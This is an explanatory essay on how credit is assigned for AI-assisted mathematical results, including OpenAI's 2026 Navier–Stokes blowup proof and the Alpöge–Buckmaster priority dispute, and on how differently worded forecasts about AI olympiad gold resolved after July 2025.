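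Smaller teams also entered, including two researchers at Cursor, a company that makes programming software, who presented a solution to Problem 6 that their system had produced autonomously. By contrast, *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records a conversation of about 48 hours between a person called Joe, two copies of Claude, and OpenAI's Codex, which checked the work. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, covers the range of entries, some of which seem to have come from week-long dialogues.

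In the second round, that June, the organisers ran four systems themselves and gave each one 24 hours with no further human input. About 30 referees assessed the answers, and seven of the ten problems received at least one acceptable solution. The organisers rated the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" in February.

Stricter supervision did not settle every question of credit, because an AI can work without any human intervention and still owe its main idea to a person. Three systems solved the June round's Problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar question. Several solutions reused the terms and even the labels from the author's paper without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that referees would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a human had written it.

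### Autonomy levels

The Google DeepMind researchers who tested Aletheia on the Erdős problems also proposed a way to label AI-assisted mathematics, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. A letter gives the degree of autonomy:

- H, primarily human: people supplied the core of the mathematics, and AI gave only minor help.
- C, collaboration: people and AI both made essential contributions.
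- A, essentially autonomous: AI generated the core of the mathematics without essential human intervention.

The result's significance is rated from 0 to 4. A level 0 result is suitable for an olympiad or a student exercise, and a level 1 result is new but too slight for a research paper. Level 2 is publishable, level 3 is a major advance that one of the top five journals would print, and level 4 is a landmark like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

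The team gave an A2 rating to a paper on eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry. Mathematicians had calculated some of these constants but had no general formula. A person asked Aletheia about three families of cases in turn, and it solved each one correctly, using methods from a field that those mathematicians didn't know well. People posed the questions and wrote the final paper, but Aletheia produced the mathematical content.

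A paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo received C2. It concerns independent sets, collections of points in a network with no two directly connected. A Gemini model proved an initial inequality. For a harder extension, Aletheia outlined a proof with the crucial ideas, and Lee and Seo made it rigorous, replacing some of its arguments with simpler ones. The AI contributed much of the strategy and the people much of the detail, the reverse of how people usually picture a mathematician working with a computer assistant.

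The labels are clearly better than "AI solved it", but some cases are still hard to classify. If a conversation with an AI merely inspires a mathematician's key idea, the result counts as H, even if the mathematician would never have had the idea otherwise. Level 2 covers most professional papers, from minor to very influential ones. The labels also don't record failures, and Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the research problems in the wider tests that led to these papers.

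The team kept AI systems off the list of authors for a different reason. An author must answer for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and only people can take that responsibility.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time, or "blow up". The question became one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which is one of the official ways to settle the problem. The company said it did not intend to claim the prize.

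OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how it got the proof:

1. On 1 September staff heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and on some easier questions.
2. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up.
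3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier questions in about 50 hours. They proved blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.
4. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also switched to a newer version of the model during the run.
5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex to collect the best insights and pass them between groups.
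6. One group, of roughly 10,000 agents, found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years for a single agent running day and night. The true figure is probably lower, because staff added agents during the run. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports the company's estimate that a similar run would have cost a customer $15 million.

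By OpenAI's account, the staff acted more like research directors than co-authors. They judged which problem looked promising and circulated ideas, but the ideas came from the agents. That would put the proof near A4 on Google's scale. If the prompts contained mathematical ideas, or if the redirection was essential, C4 would be fairer. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) is closer to C, since it describes the result as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

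### Where the method came from

About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released their own proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They had reached the proof on 15 August with a great deal of help from language models, and Buckmaster called their work a personal collaboration. He credited the underlying approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

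That approach builds a flow in stages. As Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon, each stage adds small, fine ripples to the existing flow. The flow amplifies these ripples exponentially until they dominate it, in time for the next stage. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had needed a rough outside force to make this work, but Alpöge and Buckmaster did it with a smooth one.

Buckmaster suspected that news of this work had given OpenAI the idea of using a force. Hardly anyone else was attacking the problem that way, Buckmaster said, and a model given only the problem statement would be unlikely to arrive at it in a few days. Buckmaster had also put drafts into Codex throughout the project, and said that OpenAI did not answer when asked whether its model had trained on them. Buckmaster did not claim to know that OpenAI had used the drafts, and called for an independent investigation.

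OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before its release, and acknowledged the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. But it said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

OpenAI agrees that the rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The pair's work therefore influenced when OpenAI tried the problem, even if it contributed nothing to the proof.

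Using a force is weaker evidence that information leaked. The official problem statement includes versions with a force, and OpenAI says it gave its agents every version. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. The European Mathematical Society considers OpenAI's strategy closely related to theirs and notes that OpenAI cites them. That supports the two mathematicians' claim to credit, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw Buckmaster's drafts.

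It is harder to determine whether the model was trained on those drafts. OpenAI denied that anyone looked them up, but they could still have been in the training data. The prompts and agents' messages might not show this, so an investigator would need the training records.

The two sides also disagreed about authorship. Buckmaster said that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pressed to have Alpöge removed as an author. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory". OpenAI says it offered a joint announcement that would have recognised the pair's priority.

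### The November proofs

Tao (2026) noted on 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. This is stronger than proving blowup with a smooth force, because a force of zero is also smooth. They used AI heavily and followed a route that experts had expected might work. They started with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also gave a readable proof of the corresponding result for the Euler equations. Both proofs have Lean versions.

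Who came first therefore depends on the exact result:

| Blowup result | Announced first by | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 7 September |
| Euler, with no force | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth force | OpenAI | 8 September |
| Navier–Stokes, with no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | 20 November |

Tao's post also reports that Alpöge used an internal AI model to generate an enormous Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Tao names Alpöge as the human author. OpenAI put its own name on its Navier–Stokes paper and presented the proof as its system's work. In both cases, readers can't tell from the named author how much of the mathematics came from people.

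### What Lean can settle

Lean established that both Navier–Stokes proofs are correct, and no quarrel over credit changes that. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, quotes, pointed out that Lean verification can't "settle scientific credit" or show that the discovery process was fair. Other questions need other evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
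|---|---|
| Does the proof work? | The Lean check |
| Does the formal statement match the problem people meant? | Experts' comparison of the two |
| Is the result new? | A literature search and specialists' knowledge |
| Where did the idea come from? | Dated drafts, citations, prompts and training records |
| How much did people contribute? | Complete transcripts, including failed attempts |
| Do people understand the proof? | A readable account that others can explain and use |

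The origin of an idea may stay uncertain even with good records. Google's team searched Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied its rediscovered Erdős solutions from existing papers. They still could not rule out that the model had learned the solutions in training, a risk they called "subconscious plagiarism". A transcript is better evidence of what people did during a run than of what the model had learned before it.

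Understanding a proof can also be a substantial contribution. Alpöge and Buckmaster checked their Euler proof in Lean on 22 August, then spent more than two weeks trying to understand it and make it readable. Two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from the company's solution. Whoever explains such a proof deserves credit for the explanation, even if someone else's AI found the proof.

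Live Science also quotes Tao's warning that even a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem before the original researchers do. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas private. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a draft could protect their claim to priority by helping them prove what they had written and when, but it wouldn't stop a company with 10,000 agents from overtaking them once it heard that the problem was within reach.

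## How did the same olympiad results settle different forecasts?

A bet eventually has to be settled, even if mathematicians still disagree about credit. The olympiad scores of July 2025 show how much the outcome can depend on the bet's wording. Unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored 35 points, exactly the gold cut-off. Forecasters had been writing questions about such a result since at least 2021. Given the same scores, some of these questions resolved yes, others resolved no, and one was still open a month later.

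### The IMO Grand Challenge

The strictest conditions were those of the IMO Grand Challenge, whose committee wanted somebody to build an AI that could win gold. To avoid arguments about marking, the committee proposed that the AI should receive each problem in Lean and return its proof in Lean. It also proposed these rules:

- Marking: Lean must be able to check each proof within ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge needs, and there is no partial credit.
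- Resources: the AI has four and a half hours for each set of three problems, with no other limit on the computing it uses in that time.
- Reproducibility: the AI must be open-source, easy to run again and public before the first day of the olympiad. It may not use the internet.

Without partial credit, every score is a multiple of 7, so reaching the 2024 cut-off of 29 would have required five complete proofs, worth 35 points. The rule made no difference in 2025, when the cut-off was 35.

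The two models of July 2025 met the score and time requirements, but they did not use Lean and nobody outside the companies could run them. Thaman (2025) raised this in *gdm claims gold medal*, on the Lean users' forum, on the day of Google's announcement. A participant called Ad Astra suggested that the committee relax the rules on Lean and outside access. Ad Astra argued that the Lean rule was meant to provide independent verification, and that the olympiad's own graders had now verified Google's proofs. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria after the event.

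Kevin Buzzard objected for a different reason, which was that he wanted to promote Lean and open source for their own sake. Ad Astra had assumed they were only ways of checking a result, but Buzzard wrote that the intent of the challenge "was absolutely to demand" them. If Buzzard is right, better marking could not have made up for the missing Lean proofs.

The challenge's own page calls the rules a preliminary proposal, which slightly weakens Thaman's argument. This made little difference, because Eric Wieser, another participant, did not think anybody was claiming to have met the conditions. Junyan Xu called the challenge "sort of dead" and pointed to the AIMO Prize as the contest that had actually come about. The rules still mattered outside the forum because several forecasts borrowed from them.

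### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known of these forecasts came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. They discussed the olympiad in November 2021, and Christiano set out their positions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that somebody would meet the Grand Challenge.

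Yudkowsky then noticed the open-source rule and called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction false even if the ability existed. He restated his forecast as a probability above 16% that "the technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's summary instead required an AI made before the olympiad to get gold under the Grand Challenge's time controls.

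A system finished in October 2025 could have satisfied Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's. Traders argued about this difference in Manifold's play-money market on the forecast, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One trader, AdamK, thought OpenAI's o3 could settle the matter by earning gold on the 2024 problems within the time limit, if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. Eric Neyman replied that the AI had to exist before the olympiad used to judge it. Christiano said in the same discussion that he would judge only by the 2025 olympiad.

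The market would resolve as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so its creator did not have to choose between the two versions. He confirmed on Manifold that this rule would apply even if the men disagreed, though he would first give them time to confer. This made a yes easier to get than under either man's wording alone. When a trader asked about edge cases, Yudkowsky replied on Manifold that he expected the two men to work out how the debate had settled.

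Shortly before the 2025 contest, with the market at 45%, Christiano published the conditions under which he would concede. A copy of the Manifold page from 12 July, three days before his cut-off date for building the system, already contains them:

- Proofs: the AI may write in any formal language or in ordinary language. It may generate many candidates but must choose one to submit, and only complete solutions count.
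- Translation: people may formalize the problems in any reasonable way that would not help a human contestant, but the AI must find any answer the problem asks for.
- Time: the system has four and a half hours for each day's problems. If a company gives no running time and won't clarify it, and the method seems to benefit from a lot of computing, Christiano would assume that it took longer.
- Built beforehand: the software and the computers must exist before the olympiad, and somebody must already have chosen the settings. The company may not adjust the system after seeing the problems.
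- Selection: a company may not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold. It may divide its computing among a hundred approaches in a single attempt if the system itself picks the result.
- Marking: a company may mark its own proofs if its conclusion is defensible.

These conditions covered most of what people argued about later that month. They allowed parallel work and OpenAI's use of its own markers. In doubtful cases, Christiano said he would trust a company that made its attempt within a week of the olympiad, unless there was a clear sign that it had adjusted the system after a failure.

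Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed over dates. Christiano said he wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on an attempt in late 2025, but he would accept that they had been predicting different events. He thought he would have given a version that counted such an attempt about 10% instead of 8%.

The difference didn't matter, because OpenAI and Google made their attempts in July. The market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and by mid-November 2025 it had resolved as yes, "with Paul confirming", according to a comment under Christiano's post.

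Another page for the same market shows "N/A" (cancelled), dated 9 December, but this seems to apply only to a sweepstakes version. Manifold closed that version because the resolution criteria were "not really good enough" for a sweepstakes. The page already showed the cancellation in May 2025, two months before the olympiad.

### The forecast that Christiano didn't lose

Christiano conceded the forecast about gold, but he had given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads. Both models failed on Problem 6 in 2025, which was consistent with that forecast. This is why Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, called the outcome "not super clear cut". Yudkowsky had nothing to concede on gold and had never given a probability for the hardest problem.

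Christiano had set a rule in advance to avoid choosing the hardest problem after seeing the results. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, Problem 3 would count instead.

The last exception applied in 2024. AlphaProof solved Problem 6, an algebra problem that only five students solved, but failed on Problem 3, which was combinatorics. Under Christiano's rule, AlphaProof had not solved the hardest problem, even though most people would call Problem 6 the hardest. The proof also took days, so the time limit would have excluded it anyway. If AlphaProof had been fast enough to meet the limit, the exception could have decided the outcome of the forecast.

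Christiano knew the rule was imperfect and said he would have preferred to choose after seeing the exam. A commenter had warned him that a committee doesn't choose problems to be hard for machines, and cited a 2005 inequality that suitable software could prove in one line. But if Christiano had waited until 2024 to choose, he would have been deciding his own bet. I think the fixed rule was better, despite the odd result.

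### Manifold's other olympiad markets

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* took its time limit and unlimited computing from the Grand Challenge but did not require the AI to use Lean or be open source. Problems and proofs could be in formal or ordinary language. The AI could not use the internet or see the problems in advance, and reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest.

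The July results meet these conditions if the companies' accounts of their runs are accurate. Reuters covered both scores within days (see South China Morning Post, *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*). The rules did not limit the number of attempts. One trader wanted a single submission per problem, as for students. Another replied that a machine writing formal proofs could make a billion attempts, because only solving the problem mattered. Both models submitted one proof per problem, so the answer is yes under either reading.

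*Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, a market that required public access, resolved the opposite way. Its creator required only that some people outside the company could run the AI, so a model used only by outside safety testers would qualify, but an internal system like AlphaProof would not. Neither of the two models that had scored 35 met this requirement.

The creator resolved the market as no on 29 July, citing the MathArena test, in which no public model came close to gold. A trader asked whether Huang and Yang's five solutions with Gemini 2.5 Pro should count, and suggested waiting for more results of that kind. The creator refused because of the hints and the repeated sampling.

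The creator's intention justifies that refusal better than the question's wording does. The question was whether members of the public could produce gold-level solutions with an AI model once the problems were online. Huang and Yang did roughly that, and later managed it without the hints. But the creator had explained that the market was meant to keep information about the solutions from reaching the AI, and Huang and Yang had worked on their prompts after the problems came out. Their entry would also have failed Christiano's conditions, which required the software to exist beforehand. If this market had included a similar rule, the creator would not have had to appeal to intention.

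### A silver-level score that didn't count as bronze

In Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?*, people bet on each year separately. The creator resolved 2024 as no, although AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points that summer, enough for silver. The creator then resolved 2025 as yes.

The market resolved to no because AlphaProof had worked for three days. The creator described the spirit of the market as whether an AI could beat every student who missed a bronze medal, and he thought the extra days gave AlphaProof an unfair advantage. He accepted that running time was somewhat arbitrary, since a bigger cluster of computers might have finished within the session. But he was sure that Google DeepMind had already used a lot of computing power and would have liked to announce a result within the time limit. He also noticed that the company's staff spoke of "silver-level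 performance" rather than claiming a silver medal.

The original description had no time limit and required only that the developers write and train the AI before the olympiad and that a person or a proof assistant could check its proofs in a reasonable time. On 1 January 2025, more than five months after the result, the creator added a note that running time could affect the outcome. This effectively added a condition after the event, whereas Thaman objected to removing one.

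The creator handled the decision openly. He temporarily closed the market, contacted the main holders of yes shares for 2024 and invited counterarguments. One reply was "I completely agree". He had also promised not to bet on the market. His decision matches what most people would mean by a medal, because at the students' deadline the systems had only 7 points, the score for one complete solution, which earns an honourable mention rather than a medal.

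The original text contained another possible reason to answer no. AlphaProof kept training during the contest, so a strict reader could have argued that its developers had not finished training it beforehand. The creator didn't use this argument.

At the other extreme, the only condition in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* was that an AI "must win Gold" in the competition before the end of 2025. The IMO gives medals only to students, so no AI could literally meet this condition, but nobody seems to have insisted on that reading. The mathematics option had resolved as yes by 22 July.

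### Polymarket and its two sources

Polymarket, where people trade with real money, ran a contract on whether any AI would get "a gold medal" at the IMO by the end of 2025. Traders bought and sold about $1 million of shares. The contract named the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as its sources, and it would resolve as yes if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize.

The July scores met neither condition, because both sources required a publicly shared model. "Yes" shares fell to 0.1 cents, while "no" shares, which return a dollar if no wins, traded at 99.9 cents. Someone who had read only the first sentence of the contract could have bought "yes" shares after the news from OpenAI and lost nearly all of what they paid.

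At least one trader saw the difference before the contest. When somebody on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets gave about a 30% chance of gold and Manifold about 70%, another trader suggested that the lower price was probably for an open-source AI. If every result that satisfied the stricter contract would also satisfy the looser one, those prices imply a chance of

```
0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%
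```

that a gold-level result would meet the extra conditions as well. This is only a rough estimate, because different people traded on the two sites and one of them used play money.

Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) opened that November with the same two sources. In about June 2026, traders were paying 82 cents for yes, although the previous contract had the same wording and had ended in December 2025 with yes almost worthless. They may have expected AIMO to award its prize, or they may not have read the sources closely. By August, after two Chinese companies had reported perfect scores, people had traded only about $10,000 on the contract. It runs until 31 December 2026. Those scores can't settle it by themselves because neither the Grand Challenge nor AIMO awarded them.

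### Open source on Metaculus

The open-source condition also kept Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) unresolved. In the month after the 2025 olympiad, its median forecast was 15 August 2026.

Many people followed these forecasts but ignored the condition. Mowshowitz quotes a series of median forecasts that circulated in July 2025. The median fell from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022 and 2026 by July 2024. The person who posted the series gave July 2025 as the final result. If the figures came from the Metaculus question, as seems likely, that was premature, because the two models weren't open-source.

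Bettors can also adapt existing forecast criteria and remove a condition they dislike. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet with Michael Vassar that used conditions similar to Metaculus's but allowed closed models. Mowshowitz agreed to decide the outcome if the two sides could not. Under these terms the July scores win the bet. The Metaculus criteria also required the olympiad to be the most recent one at the time of the result. This rules out older exams but lets a machine attempt the 2025 problems any time before July 2026. Christiano's requirement that the system be built beforehand was stricter.

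### The outcomes compared

"By its terms" marks an outcome that follows from the published conditions, where the other entries give a recorded decision or market price.

| Question | Main conditions | Outcome for July 2025 | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean problems and proofs, students' time limit, open source beforehand | No, by its terms | Lean and open source |
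| Christiano–Yudkowsky market on Manifold | Gold; either man acknowledges it | Yes | Christiano's confirmation |
| Christiano's hardest problem | Problem 6 in 2025, same time limit | No, by its terms | Problem 6 remained unsolved |
| Manifold, gold at IMO 2025 | Students' time limit, any amount of computing, any language | Yes, by its terms | No requirement for Lean or release |
| Manifold, public access | Some outsiders can run the AI | No | Public access, with no help from the solutions |
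| Manifold, bronze or higher | AI trained beforehand; running time considered | Yes (2024: no) | Running time |
| Manifold, several olympiads | AI "must win Gold" | Yes | Creator's loose reading |
| Polymarket, 2025 | Grand Challenge or AIMO shows a winner | Traded to no | Named sources |
| Metaculus | Open-source AI | Still open in August 2025 | Open source |

### What the decision does to a forecaster's score

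A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

```
Brier score = (p − o)²
```

Here p is the probability given to yes, and o is 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and certainty in the wrong outcome scores 1. Christiano's 8% forecast scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.846 if the question resolves yes and 0.08² = 0.006 if it resolves no.

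The Forecasting Research Institute had collected similar forecasts in a tournament from June to October 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and domain experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts the July 2025 results as gold-level performance. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%.

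| Forecast of gold | Probability | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Manifold, 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.303 | 0.203 |

The ranking of forecasts in the yes column reverses in the no column. The Manifold traders also had three more years of evidence than the others, so their score does little to show who was the better forecaster.

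A single decision about how to resolve a question can noticeably change a forecaster's average score over several questions. Suppose a forecaster gave the olympiad question a 2.3% chance of resolving as yes and had an average Brier score of 0.10 on nine other questions. The average over all ten is about 0.19 if the olympiad question resolves as yes and 0.09 if it resolves as no.

The institute reported that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. One question was about the olympiad and the other three were about scores on standard AI tests. If the institute had required Lean and open source, and the participants had given the same probabilities, the olympiad would have counted as a correct forecast for both groups. The averages would have risen to about 34% and 45%. Superforecasters would still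 have been behind the experts, but the underestimate of AI progress would have looked much smaller.

Christiano and Yudkowsky used a different score, without money. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%. Christiano offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", which corresponds to having given the outcome twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for no was slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano at first wrote that a win should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own in a combined forecast, but he withdrew this as a recommendation after a commenter called it far too strong, given how little either of them had studied the olympiad.

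Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. An open-source rule would have been a poor guide to that update, because a company's decision to publish a model is weak evidence of how soon AI could transform the world.

A score can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the extra clauses. Suppose one person gives gold a 5% chance and is sure that any winner would be open-source. Another gives gold a 50% chance but sees only a 10% chance that any winner would be open-source. On a question that requires both, both people should answer 5%, and both score 0.0025 when it resolves as no. On a question about gold alone, the first would score 0.9025 after July 2025 and the second 0.25.
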